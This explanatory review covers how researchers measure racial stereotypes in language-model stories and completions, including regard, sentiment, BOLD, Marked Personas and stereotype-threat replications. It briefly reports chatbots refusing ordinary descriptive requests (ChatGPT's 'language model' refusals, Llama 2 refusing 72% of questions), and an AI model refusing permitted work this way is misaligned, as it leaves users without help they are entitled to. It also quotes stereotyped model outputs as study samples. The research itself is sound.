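# Racial stereotypes in stories written by language models: occupation, culture and racial hardship

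## What it means for generated stories to stereotype a racial group

A language model stereotypes racial groups in its stories when it tends to give characters of different races different jobs, customs and troubles. Researchers have studied this pattern since about 2019, at first by having models finish sentences and later by having them write whole stories and comparing the stories across racial groups.

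The comparisons use descriptors, the words and phrases that a text attaches to a character. Three kinds matter most. Descriptors of occupation and success include "engineer", "founded a company" and "cleans offices". Cultural descriptors include references to food, festivals, religion and heritage, and phrases such as "bridges cultural divides". Descriptors of adverse experiences refer to hardships such as racism, a language barrier or displacement by war.

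In *What Are Chatbots’ Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) sorted stereotypes differently. They asked four models for the characteristics associated with 87 social categories, then used a clustering program to group the answers into 14 dimensions, including occupations, ability, status, geography and beliefs. The answers also predicted how the models told stories about the same categories. Hardship is not one of the dimensions. It may be missing because models asked for characteristics list traits, whereas racism and displacement are events.

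### Counting across many stories

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a different story on every run. A single story about an Asian engineer or a Black entrepreneur doesn't show that the model is biased, because a model that assigned each occupation equally often to every group would also write such a story sometimes. A researcher has to generate many stories from prompts that differ only in the group and compare how often characters from each group have a given occupation.

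In a hypothetical study, a researcher generates 200 stories about Asian characters and 200 about Black characters. The main character is an engineer in 50 of the stories about Asian characters (25%) and 10 of the stories about Black characters (5%). The size of the gap is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of five to one.

Statistical significance concerns how easily chance alone could produce a gap this large if the model treated the groups alike. Under that assumption, the best estimate of the shared rate is 60 in 400, or 15%. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance, is √(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.036. The gap of 0.20 is 5.6 standard errors, well above the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

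If each group had only 20 stories, with 5 engineers in one group and 1 in the other, the gap would still be 20 points, but it would span only 1.8 standard errors and miss the threshold for significance. With 20,000 stories per group, and 1,100 engineers in one and 1,000 in the other, the gap would pass at 2.2 standard errors, even though it would be half a percentage point, too small for a reader to notice. A study therefore needs to report both the size of the gap and the number of standard errors it spans.

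Someone who tests a thousand descriptors at the usual 5% threshold should expect about fifty false alarms. Also, 200 stories from one prompt show only how the model behaves under that prompt, and rewording the prompt might change the results. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) tested the effect of wording with six versions of its request. For each version, it generated 15 personas (short descriptions of one imagined person) per group from each of two models, and it found no significant difference between versions in the most frequent words.

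A gap that survives such checks is an association, meaning that the descriptor appears more often in texts about one group than in comparable texts about others. A stereotype, by contrast, is a generalised belief, flattering or not, that ties a trait, role or experience to a social group. Cheng and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires scholars to have already documented that people broadly attach the trait to the group in a way that reinforces existing hierarchies. If a model made its Black characters beekeepers unusually often, that would be an association but probably not a stereotype, unless there were evidence that people associate Black people with beekeeping.

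The harm from stereotyped stories is mostly representational, meaning that it comes from how a text portrays a group. A study of stories does not measure the separate harm of denying members of a group a job, a loan or a service.

### How race gets into a story

Cheng and colleagues draw on the linguist Linda Waugh's observation that US texts usually refer to White people without mentioning their race and often label everyone else. A group whose identity is usually mentioned is called marked, and the group that readers assume by default is called unmarked. Several researchers have built measuring methods on this contrast. It also complicates prompt design, because "Write about a Black woman who opens a shop" both supplies a race and signals that race is worth mentioning. Some of the resulting story may be a response to that signal. Adding "White" to the comparison prompt evens out the wording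 but produces a phrase that ordinary fiction seldom contains.

A prompt that names the character's race or ethnicity gives an explicit cue. An implicit cue, such as a surname or dialect, suggests race without naming it. The two kinds of cue can produce different associations. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and an older language model with the names of social groups and with surnames common among Hispanic, Asian and White Americans. Some patterns that appeared with the surnames did not appear with the group names.

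The remaining design is open casting, in which the prompt leaves race unstated and the researcher counts the characters of each race in roles such as surgeon and cleaner. Explicit cues show how often an Asian character is an engineer, whereas open casting shows how often an engineer is Asian, which also depends on how many Asian characters the model writes. Suppose a model makes a quarter of its Asian characters engineers and a tenth of its White ones, but when race is unstated, 90% of its characters are White and 5% are Asian. Its open-casting stories will then contain about seven White engineers for every Asian one. A researcher who used only explicit cues would report a cliché about Asian engineers, while one who used only open casting would report that Asian engineers are missing.

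### Three baselines

An association is a difference in how the stories portray racial groups. Whether that difference is a fault depends on what the stories ought to look like. Researchers can judge it against equal treatment of the groups, real-world statistics or text written by people.

The invented model from earlier, which made 25% of Asian characters and 5% of Black characters engineers, is biased by the standard of equal treatment because the rates differ. If 6% of Asian workers and 2% of Black workers in the real workforce were engineers, the model would also exaggerate a real difference, turning a ratio of three into a ratio of five. If human authors given the same prompts made 40% of their Asian characters and 4% of their Black characters engineers, their ratio would be ten, and the model would exaggerate less than they do. A second model that made 5% of both groups engineers would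 satisfy equal treatment, but by the workforce standard it would erase a real difference.

None of the baselines works equally well for every family of descriptor. Equal treatment is a sensible standard for jobs, but it can be unreasonable for cultural references, because nobody expects Diwali to appear as often in stories about Mexican American families as in stories about Indian ones. A better comparison for cultural references is how often characters from each group get any such reference, and whether the stories ever give White characters a heritage.

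Comparing stories with real-world statistics requires choosing a population, and a story rarely specifies one. The workforce of the United States differs from that of Britain, and recent immigrants differ from their grandchildren. Fiction also doesn't show occupations in their real proportions; detectives, for example, are overrepresented. There is also a moral objection. A gap in the workforce may itself result from discrimination, in which case a model that reproduces it presents the result of an injustice as a neutral fact. For a phrase like "bridges cultural divides", there is no official statistic to compare against.

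Human-written text avoids some of this, since it shows what people write when given the same request. But people stereotype too, so the comparison depends on who wrote the text. Cheng and colleagues took their human texts from an earlier study by Kambhatla and colleagues, in which Black and White crowd-workers in the United States described themselves, first as they were and then as if they belonged to the other group. The descriptions of an imagined Black self contained the most stereotypes. Comparing a model with those texts is therefore an easier test than comparing it with Black people's accounts of themselves.

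Whether models stereotype more than people do can depend on whether one measures frequency or hostility, even when the human texts used for comparison stay the same. Using published lists of attributes that Americans stereotypically assign to Black and White people, Cheng and colleagues found a higher share of listed words in personas written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in those written by people. The human writers, however, used a wider range of the listed words. The models' personas contained only the more flattering ones, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "criminal", "lazy" or "uneducated".

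### Flattering descriptors and unhappy prompts

That result makes it important to distinguish two uses of "positive". A descriptor's valence is how favourable its wording is, so "brilliant" is positive and "lazy" is negative. A prompt's valence is whether it specifies good events, bad events or both, or leaves the tone open. The two vary independently. A prompt about a terrible year may produce a "resilient" heroine, and a prompt about success may produce a hero who has to overcome a language barrier.

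Whether a prompt asks for good or bad events matters most for descriptors of hardship. A request for misfortune will increase hardship for characters of every race, so the increase alone is not evidence of stereotyping. The relevant evidence is a difference between groups in the misfortunes their characters suffer under the same prompt. Even then, researchers dispute whether a story that depicts racism stereotypes its victim.

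Two groups can receive equally kind words about quite different things, and a measure of descriptor valence alone would miss the difference. Nicolas and Caliskan illustrate this in their 2024 paper with nurses and doctors. Americans who rate the two on numerical scales find both warm and competent, but when asked to list characteristics freely, they mostly write about warmth for nurses and competence for doctors. Models behave similarly. In GPT-3.5's answers about social groups, how favourable the competence words were explained only about 6% of the variation in how often competence came up. The competence words it produced for Hispanic and White surnames did not differ significantly in favourability, but the share of content about competence differed markedly.

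### Why favourable stereotypes can do harm

A positive stereotype describes people favourably but still reduces them to their group. Americans have become much less willing to voice negative stereotypes in recent decades, but Siy and Cheryan (2016) point out that this change has largely not extended to positive ones, because speakers regard them as praise.

People are less likely to object to a positive stereotype than to a negative one. Kay, Day and colleagues (2013), in *The insidious (and ironic) effects of positive stereotypes*, gave undergraduates a fake newspaper article reporting research on racial differences. When the article described Black people as better athletes, 44% of readers noticed bias in it, compared with 74% when it described them as less intelligent. In another experiment, the article on athletes produced no more negative emotion than an article about the seabed.

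The same article did change what readers believed. Students who had read it rated differences between Black and White people as more biological, at 6.0 on a nine-point scale, against 5.1 after the seabed article and 4.9 after the article on intelligence. Kay and colleagues repeated this experiment with new students and got the same pattern. They then showed American adults ten short profiles of men, two of whom had stereotypically Black names, and asked how likely each man was to cheat or be involved in a crime. The average rating for the Black-named men was 5.3 after the article on athletes, 4.4 after the one on the seabed and 4.5 after one describing Black people as violent. Their preferred explanation is that readers are on guard against an unfriendly claim but accept a compliment, and the rest of the stereotype along with it.

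These experiments are small, with between 48 and 154 participants before exclusions, and they concern a single stereotype. Several of the results are only just statistically significant. The article also presented its claim as findings from *Science* and *Nature*, which may by itself have suggested a biological explanation, as Kay and colleagues concede. The evidence applies less directly to generated fiction, because the article explicitly asserted a difference between races, while a story about one athletic Black teenager makes no claim about anyone else. If such stories teach readers a generalisation, they presumably do so through repetition, which these experiments did not test.

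Another argument is that praising someone as "resilient" presupposes that they have had a great deal to endure. Cheng and colleagues found this word and related ones concentrated in personas of Black women and other women of colour. They cite research linking the ideal of the Strong Black Woman to psychological distress and poor health, and argue that expecting resilience makes the conditions that require it look normal. The health research concerns an ideal that women live with, so it is indirect evidence about the effect of reading a story, but the point about what "resilient" presupposes does not depend on that research.

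### Stereotype threat and its replication record

Anyone claiming that stereotyped stories lower the school results of children who read them would probably cite stereotype threat, the theory that people do worse on a difficult test when they fear confirming a negative belief about their group. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced the theory in 1995 with experiments on Black and White students, and according to one count, 300 studies had followed by 2015.

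Tomeh (2022) cites a review which found that 91% of the journal articles and 56% of the textbooks describing Steele and Aronson's 1995 experiments wrongly said that the gap between Black and White students' scores disappeared when stereotype threat was removed. Steele and Aronson had adjusted the scores for students' earlier results on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Without the threat, there was still a gap, of the size those earlier results predicted.

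The evidence that stereotype threat lowers women's mathematics scores is now weak. In *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,064 Dutch secondary school students and found no effect on the girls' scores. In *Registered Replication Report*, Stoevenbelt and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known 2005 experiment eight times with 1,502 participants. The original experiment, with 45 women, had found that threat lowered their scores by 0.82 standard deviations. The replications found an effect of 0.006 standard deviations, which is effectively zero.

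Whether stereotype threat affects test scores is a more open question for race. Warne and Larsen (2024) are sceptical in *Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans*. They note that only two earlier reviews had reported results for African Americans separately, one covering 16 studies and the other 10. They also point to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and not null ones. By their account, moderate publication bias can make a nonexistent effect look like 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of about 0.2 estimated by the theory's proponents. Alston, Darity and colleagues ran a stereotype threat experiment at a historically Black university and found no effect on scores, whether a Black woman or a White man conducted the session.

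In *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Murphy defends stereotype threat theory after more than twenty years of work on it. Murphy argues that the experience of threat is real and nearly universal, but that it lowers scores only when the test is very hard and the stakes are high. Murphy adds that a newly accepted meta-analysis finds the effect fading for women in mathematics but persisting for race. It is fair to distinguish feeling threatened from scoring worse, but doing so makes the theory harder to refute. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the 2026 replications, argues that the theory's defenders should specify in advance when scores should fall. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA005* is the test best placed to settle the matter for race. It is a plan to recruit about 2,700 Black students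 at 27 American sites and compare several ways of raising and lowering the threat.

A smaller body of similar research on flattering stereotypes has the same problem. Cheryan and Bodenhausen, in *When Positive Stereotypes Threaten Intellectual Performance*, found that Asian American women did worse on a mathematics test after a pointed reminder of their ethnicity, apparently because of the expectations attached to it. Earlier work had found that a subtle reminder improved scores, but *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility* tested this under a preregistered plan and found no change. There is modest evidence that flattering stereotypes change what other people believe about a group, and it is a better reason to worry about stories than the evidence on test performance.

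## Early audits that had models complete sentences

The language models of 2019 and 2020 continued text that a user had started, rather than holding a conversation. So to find out what a model associated with a race, researchers gave it an unfinished sentence about someone of that race, collected hundreds of endings and scored them.

### Regard and sentiment

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, wrote ten sentence openings for models to complete. Five concerned occupation, as in "The Black man worked as", and five concerned respect, with phrases such as "was known for". They tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, and an older Google model. In one pair of completions, GPT-2 wrote that the Black man worked as "a pimp for 15 years" and that the White man had a career ending with the presidency of the United States.

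Earlier work had mostly scored text by sentiment, meaning how positive or negative its language is. Two popular sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, presumably because none of the words is emotional. Sheng and colleagues therefore proposed measuring regard instead, meaning how favourably a text leads people to see the person it describes. A sentence can have positive sentiment but negative regard, as in "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy". The reverse is true of a sentence about a man known for his kindness who died alone.

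In their instructions to human raters, working as a doctor raises regard, while working as a waitress leaves it unchanged. Being murdered by a neighbour also has no effect, because the murder is not a characteristic of the victim. Regard therefore does not capture many of the hardships that later studies of stories were designed to count.

Three people rated each of 360 completions for sentiment and regard, with "XYZ" in place of the group so that they could not tell whom the sentence was about. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.95 for the respect prompts, where 1 would mean that they ranked the completions identically, but only 0.70 for the occupation prompts. People describe respect with adjectives, which sentiment captures well, but they usually name jobs in neutral language.

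Sheng and colleagues then trained a program on 212 of the rated sentences to predict regard, and applied it to 500 completions per group for each kind of prompt. GPT-2's completions showed negative regard for Black people more often than for White people, under both the occupation and the respect prompts. This gap was wider than the gap in negative sentiment. The Google model showed smaller differences. The direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size, since the program was tested on only 30 sentences and mislabelled about a fifth of them.

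A regard score also doesn't show which jobs the model named. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) counted the jobs in 396,000 GPT-2 completions, with 7,000 for each opening, such as "The Asian man works as a". Security guard was among the five most frequent jobs for men of all four ethnicities they tested, at 6% to 9% of completions. For Asian men the most frequent job was waiter, at 9%, although the most common occupation among Asian American men in 2019 was software developer. Engineer, a stereotypical job for Asian people, was not in the top five. "Prostitute" reached the top five only for Black women, at 5%.

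Kirk and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 matched the ethnic make-up of real American occupations fairly closely. Part of that match comes from their method, which rescaled the model's output to each group's actual share of the workforce. A model that ignored ethnicity would therefore also have come close for any job whose workers resemble the workforce as a whole.

### The race analysis in the GPT-3 paper

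OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, came with a short analysis of race by its developers. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) generated 800 completions for each of a set of openings, such as "The Black woman was very" and "People would describe the Asian person as". They picked out the words that appeared disproportionately often with each race and looked up their sentiment scores in the SentiWordNet dictionary. The paper's scale runs from -100 to 100, with "amicable" at 87.5, "sloping" at 0 and "wretched" at -87.5.

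The test covered seven models of different sizes. "Asian" had the highest sentiment in three of them, and "Black" had the lowest in five. The differences narrowed slightly in the larger models.

Brown and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in their own audit. The prompts pushed the model to talk about race, so the results do not show how it writes about people when race is not the topic. The method also scores words without their context, so a passage about slavery lowers the score for "Black" even if it condemns slavery.

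Text written by people gives a similar ranking. *The Pile* (2021), which describes a large collection of text for training language models, reports the average sentiment of words near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". "Black" again came last, and "hispanic/latino" came slightly ahead of "asian". The average was negative for every group, possibly because news reports often mention race when describing suspects. A low score can therefore reflect the situations in which writers mention race. The pattern persisted in a model three times as large as GPT-3. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a similar test of that model, in which negative words were again most common near "Black".

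### BOLD and its small numbers

Few people write sentences that begin "The Black man was very". To get more natural prompts, *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) took 23,679 from Wikipedia, of which 7,657 concern race. Each race prompt is the first few words of a sentence about someone on Wikipedia's lists of African, Asian, European, or Hispanic and Latino Americans, such as "Over the years, Isaac Hayes was able". The prompt need not mention race, so the cue to race is usually the name of a real and often famous person. The completion may then reflect what the model has learned about Isaac Hayes rather than what it associates with Black Americans.

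Dhamala and colleagues tested GPT-2, Google's BERT, and CTRL, a model that users can steer towards a style of writing. They ran CTRL in three styles, one based on Wikipedia and two on Reddit forums. They also scored the original Wikipedia sentences for comparison. Before scoring, they replaced each name with "Person" so that the name could not affect the result.

Their headline figures for sentiment and toxicity (abusive or hateful language) appear to pool the five sets of model output with Wikipedia's own sentences, and they do not describe any single model. With this pooling, the reported proportions correspond to whole numbers of texts, which the table lists.

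| Group | Texts, including Wikipedia's | Negative sentiment | Toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 11,124 | 8.2% | 33 (0.30%) |
| European American | 29,034 | 7.5% | 56 (0.19%) |
| Hispanic and Latino American | 618 | 7.0% | 1 (0.16%) |
| Asian American | 5,166 | 4.9% | 4 (0.08%) |

African Americans had the highest rate on both measures, but toxic texts were very rare for every group. The toxicity gap between African and European Americans is about a tenth of a percentage point. By the calculation used earlier for engineers, that is 1.98 standard errors, which is barely significant. The figure for Hispanic and Latino Americans is based on a single text. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because in a check the toxicity program missed about a third of the texts that human raters considered toxic.

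Dhamala and colleagues report regard separately for each source of text, but only for African and European Americans. GPT-2's completions had negative regard 30.6% of the time for African Americans and 30.3% for European Americans. The largest gap in negative regard was in Wikipedia's sentences, at 13.8% against 12.5%. The gap never exceeded one percentage point in the models' output. Dhamala and colleagues describe most of the models as more biased than Wikipedia, but the figures for negative regard by race do not support this, because most of the models were considerably more negative than Wikipedia about both groups.

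Another of their measures estimates the emotional tone of a text from its individual words. It classed a larger share of the African American texts than the European American ones as clearly negative (3.4% against 2.7%), but also a larger share as clearly positive (35.3% against 32.2%). Reporting only one of these comparisons could make the same texts seem hostile or flattering, depending on which one was reported.

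### Favourable adjectives and violent completions

The first well-known attempt to reduce a bias by changing the tone of a prompt concerned religion. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times and found violence in 66 of the completions, compared with about 15% for Christians. GPT-3 still produced violent completions when the prompt added a peaceful setting, in which the two men entered a mosque to worship.

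Placing a favourable sentence before the opening, such as "Muslims are hard-working," helped more. Abid and colleagues tried 50 randomly chosen positive adjectives in 500 prompts, and the rate of violent completions fell from 66% to 46%. They then ran 120 new prompts with the six adjectives that had worked best, and the rate fell to 20%, still above the rate for Christians.

The adjectives that reduced violent completions were not opposites of "violent". "Calm" made no significant difference, whereas "luxurious" worked well because it changed the subject to expensive restaurants and large bills, although the two men still robbed a bank in one completion. Any experiment on prompt valence faces this problem, since a happier prompt usually also changes what the story is about.

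Abid and colleagues identified violence by searching for keywords, which makes the exact rates uncertain. Their list includes "shot" and "ax", and a keyword counted even when it was only part of a word. Taken literally, this rule would count one of their own printed examples, in which two men order "two shots of vodka". Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, read each of their own violent completions. In 27% of them, the character from the prompt did not commit the violence, and in another 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. If the same was true of the 2021 completions, the original rate of 66% overstates how often GPT-3 depicted Muslims as violent criminals. But such miscounting is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Muslims and Christians, because Abid and colleagues used the same keywords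 for both.

### What the scores miss

Sentiment and regard scores rate a text from good to bad, while toxicity scores rate only how bad it is. A flattering cliché therefore scores well. Under Sheng and colleagues' instructions, calling someone smart raises regard, so a model that made every Asian character a mathematical genius could score very well on all three measures. The high sentiment for "Asian" in the GPT-3 paper might come from that stereotype or from ordinary friendly descriptions, and the score cannot distinguish between them. The flattering personas of Black people discussed earlier would also look harmless on these measures.

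The scores also miss differences in content between equally favourable texts, as with the nurses and doctors discussed earlier. *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022), a study of how chatbots respond to people who mention their identity, rejected the use of a sentiment program because putting such varied replies on a single scale from positive to negative produced a number that was too hard to interpret.

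Sentiment and regard scores would also miss racial differences in the kinds of hardship characters face. A story in which a Black woman confronts a racist landlord has a low sentiment score because it contains many negative words, while the regard score for her may stay neutral or even rise. Neither score would show whether the model writes mainly Black characters facing racist landlords and mainly White characters going through divorces.

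Whether a study finds bias can also depend on which score it uses. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) compared completions about women and men and found a large difference in toxicity scores but not in sentiment scores. The programs that assign the scores are also biased. DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), warns that toxicity programs can give high scores to harmless sentences merely because they mention certain identity groups. Results from different years may not be comparable. According to *ROBBIE* (2023), the toxicity program used for BOLD is not publicly available, so later users of the same prompts have had to substitute another.

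### After chat training

These weaknesses mattered less while models still produced many openly hostile sentences. Around 2022, developers began to train models on human ratings of their answers, partly to stop them from insulting people. Hemmatian and Varshney repeated Abid and colleagues' test on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had retrained this way. Only about 3% of the completions about Muslims were violent, and none of those about Christians or Hindus were. But when they replaced the word "Muslim" with common Muslim names, violent completions became several times more frequent.

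The improvement did not last. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found a much stronger bias in ChatGPT when the prompt named the religion, though still weaker than the bias reported in 2021.

Chat models appeared almost unbiased on the older benchmarks. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the chat models produced effectively no toxic text on a benchmark of sentences about minority groups, and that their completions of the BOLD prompts were more positive than those of the models without chat training. *Code Llama* (2023) gives the BOLD results by race for three sizes of the chat model. In all three, average sentiment was higher for African Americans (0.40 to 0.43) than for European Americans (0.35 to 0.40), on a scale from -1 to 1. Someone relying on this benchmark might conclude that the bias had disappeared or even reversed.

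In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) gave seven chat models about 2,000 unfinished questions each, such as "Why are Black fathers", covering more than 170 social groups. Six of the models produced between 0 and 12 toxic responses each. Llama 2 refused to answer 72% of the time, and the toxicity count excluded refusals, so its near-perfect result is weak evidence of what it would have written. They then removed the formatting that marks text as conversation, so that the models simply continued the sentence, as GPT-2 had done. The same six models now produced between 106 and 155 toxic responses each. Chat training had evidently made the associations harder to elicit without removing them.

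Without the chat formatting, Llama 2 also completed one question as "Why are Asian people so good at math?" This would probably get a low toxicity score. Leidinger and Rogers observe that toxicity scores identify only the most jarring responses, so they also measured sentiment and regard, but a compliment scores well on those too.

Researchers still use these scores. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses a standard sentiment program and the regard program that Sheng and colleagues developed in 2019. *From Minds to Models* (2026), a small study of 378 responses from three GPT models, found that average sentiment was positive for every racial group, from 0.27 for Middle Eastern people to 0.60 for Europeans. The average for African Americans was 0.45. With 42 responses per group, that is only about 1.4 standard errors below the European average, and even a reliable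 gap would not show what the models wrote about either group.

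## Experiments that state the character's race

After chat training made open insults rare, researchers needed a way to compare friendly texts. In the simplest experiment, they state the character's race in the prompt, keep everything else the same, and look for words that the model uses more for one race than for another. Cheng and colleagues developed the best-known method of this kind in *Marked Personas*.

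### Finding the distinctive words

Cheng and colleagues chose five racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Latine, Middle Eastern and White) and three genders (man, woman and nonbinary person). GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4 each wrote 90 personas for each of the 15 combinations, 2,700 in total. A typical prompt was "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." One of the six prompts came from Kambhatla and colleagues (2022), in *Surfacing Racial Stereotypes through Identity Portrayal*, and told the writer to convince readers of the character's race and gender without stating them. Cheng and colleagues concede that this instruction arguably encourages stereotypes, so most of their prompts omit it.

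To compare two sets of personas, they used a statistic called the weighted log-odds ratio. The odds of a word are the number of times it appears divided by the number of times any other word appears. A plain ratio of odds works badly for rare words, because a word that appears once in one set and never in the other has an infinite ratio. The weighting solves this by adding the word's count in the rest of the dataset to both sides, which pulls the two odds together. The z-score is the difference between the logarithms of the two odds, divided by its standard error:

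z = (ln odds₁ − ln odds₂) / √(1/count₁ + 1/count₂)

As an invented example, suppose that the personas of Black women contain "resilience" 40 times in 10,000 words, the White personas contain it 6 times in 30,000, and the rest of the dataset contains it 60 times in 110,000. Adding the counts from the rest of the dataset to each group gives 100 uses in 120,000 words for Black women and 66 in 140,000 for White people. The odds are 100/119,900 for Black women and 66/139,934 for White people, a ratio of about 1.77, and the natural logarithm of 1.77 is 0.57. The standard error is √(1/100 + 1/66), or 0.159. Dividing 0.57 by 0.159 gives a z-score of about 3.6, well above the threshold of 1.96.

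For a group defined by both race and gender, a word must pass the threshold in two comparisons to make the list. For Black women, the first is with White personas of every gender and the second is with personas of men of every race. If the men's personas contain "resilience" 25 times in 50,000 words, the second z-score is 3.3, and the word makes the list.

In this example, the word appears in Black women's personas at 20 times the rate it does in White ones, but the weighting reduces the ratio to 1.77. Cheng and colleagues rank words by z-score, which reflects how reliable a difference is more than how large it is, so a word near the top of a list isn't necessarily common.

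The double test is meant to find stereotypes specific to a combination such as Black women. But because the White personas include men and nonbinary people, a word that a model uses for women of every race, such as "her", can pass both tests. Of the 18 words listed for Black women in GPT-4's personas, all but "prints" also appear in the full lists for Black people or for women. Comparing Black women with White women and with Black men would have been a stricter test.

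To check the lists, Cheng and colleagues deleted explicit references to race and gender from the personas, then trained a program to recognise each group's personas. It was right 96% of the time for GPT-4 and 92% for GPT-3.5. However, the program only had to decide whether a persona belonged to a given group, and for a single race, always answering no would have been right 80% of the time. More usefully, the log-odds method had also found many of the words the program relied on.

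### Human writers and the trouble with word lists

Kambhatla and colleagues, whose experiment supplied the human texts for comparison, trained programs to distinguish people's descriptions of themselves from their descriptions of an imagined self of the other race. Some of the words that best identified an imagined self were known stereotypes. White participants appeared to generalise more than Black participants.

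As described earlier, models used more words from published lists of stereotypes than people did, but only the favourable ones. However, GPT-3.5's White personas contained a higher rate of words from the Black stereotype list than its Black personas did, so the results don't simply show models stereotyping Black people. One persona described a White man as generally "tall and athletic", and both adjectives are on the list. Cheng and colleagues found the same reversal in ChatGPT.

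The reversal exposes two faults in word lists. A list counts "athletic" as a Black stereotype even when it describes a White man, so a model that describes everyone's physique scores high. A list also misses any stereotype its compilers left out. In one GPT-4 persona, a Black woman calls her hair a crown passed down from generations of strong Black women. The list would catch hardly any of that passage, although the theme recurs across the Black personas. The finding that models stereotype more than people do is therefore less secure than the finding that their descriptions differ by race, which doesn't depend on a list.

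### Praise with a racial pattern

The table gives some of the most distinctive words in GPT-4's personas.

| Group | Distinctive words |
|---|---|
| White | blue, fair, blonde, pale, freckles |
| Black | strength, resilience, community, powerful, crown |
| Asian | almond-shaped, petite, smooth, delicate, heritage |
| Middle Eastern | headscarf, hijab, religious, traditional, culture |
| Latine | vibrant, roots, heritage, family, passionate, dancing |

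The words in the White list are nearly all about colouring, while the other lists also cover ancestry, custom and temperament. In the sample personas, a White man burns in the sun if he forgets his sunscreen, while an Asian woman has eyes that seem to hold the secrets of her ancestry and a Middle Eastern nonbinary person wears eyeliner in the style of ancient Egyptian royalty. Cheng and colleagues call this othering, which means presenting people as essentially different from an unstated norm. They argue that even "petite" makes sense only by comparison with a White body.

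Some words on these lists are ordinary descriptions rather than stereotypes. "Coily", for example, is distinctive of Black personas but simply describes hair, and a statistical test can't distinguish it from a cliché. Cheng and colleagues make that judgement by connecting the words to existing criticism of film, news and literature. The evidence of stereotyping is stronger when several words fit the same stereotype. For Latina women, GPT-4 produced "vibrant", "curves", "curvaceous" and "rhythm", which together match a familiar sexualised image.

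None of these words is negative according to a standard sentiment program, and one likely reason is how developers trained the models. The closest criterion to stereotyping in OpenAI's published instructions for the people who rated its models' answers was whether an answer denigrates a protected group. Raters following that rule would have no reason to mark down a story for describing a Black woman as proud and resilient.

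Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) provide some evidence for this explanation in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of their study of chatbots' stereotypes. They asked models to list 50 characteristics that most Americans associate with various social groups. On a scale from -1 to 1, two models with chat training gave favourable answers on average, with scores of 0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Mixtral. A version of Llama 3 without chat training averaged -0.03, which is not significantly different from zero. But these are three different models, so the gap may have other causes.

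Efforts to counter stereotypes might create new associations. In GPT-3.5's personas, "leader" and "powerful" were distinctive only of Black people, and "independent" only of women. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's attempts to reduce bias caused this, but they could not check because the company doesn't publish its methods. They object to such words because people usually mention a quality when it is worth remarking on, so a text that calls only women independent implies that independence is unusual in a woman.

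ChatGPT's personas also mention work and hardship. With four of the six prompts, between 67% and 100% of its answers contained the phrase "language model", which usually signalled a refusal to describe someone on the basis of race. Cheng and colleagues therefore took ChatGPT's word lists only from the other two prompts, which produced no such answers. Both included an instruction not to state the character's race and gender, and one was the prompt about convincing readers. The distinctive words for White people included "finance", "marketing", "golf" and "hiking", those for Asian people included "education", "discipline" and "parents", and those for Black people included "racism", "discrimination", "challenges" and "prove". Neither prompt mentioned adversity, but a model told not to name a character's race may mention racism to hint at it.

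### Success, culture and hardship in one plot

Personas have no plot, so Cheng and colleagues also generated 30 stories for each of the 15 groups, using plain prompts such as "Write a story about a Black woman." The only distinctive words they report for White characters, apart from the racial label and characters' names, are neutral ones like "town". Stories about Asian characters featured "martial arts", "Beijing" and "Shanghai", and stories about Middle Eastern characters featured "village", "desert" and "culture".

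They also report that resilience carried over from the personas to the stories, particularly for women of colour. The word lists only partly support this. "Hard", "worked" and "determined" were distinctive of Latine characters, and "dreams" was distinctive of women in general. The only distinctive words for Black characters were the racial label and names such as Tyler and Nathaniel. With 90 stories per race and widely varied plots, the method may have been too weak to detect a recurring theme.

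The three families of descriptor can appear in the same story. In one of their samples, Li Hua moves from China to the United States as a girl, earns a degree in computer science and joins a prestigious technology firm. She constantly has to prove herself, and after a few years she notices how few Asian women work in the industry. She embraces her heritage, which motivates her to work harder, and becomes one of the firm's top engineers.

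Every element of that story is favourable to Li Hua, and each is also associated with her race. Her occupation, engineering, fits a common stereotype of Asian people, her hardship comes from being Asian and a woman, and she draws on her culture for the strength to overcome it. A count of descriptors would record an engineer, a reference to heritage and an obstacle at work, but not that the plot makes each one depend on the others.

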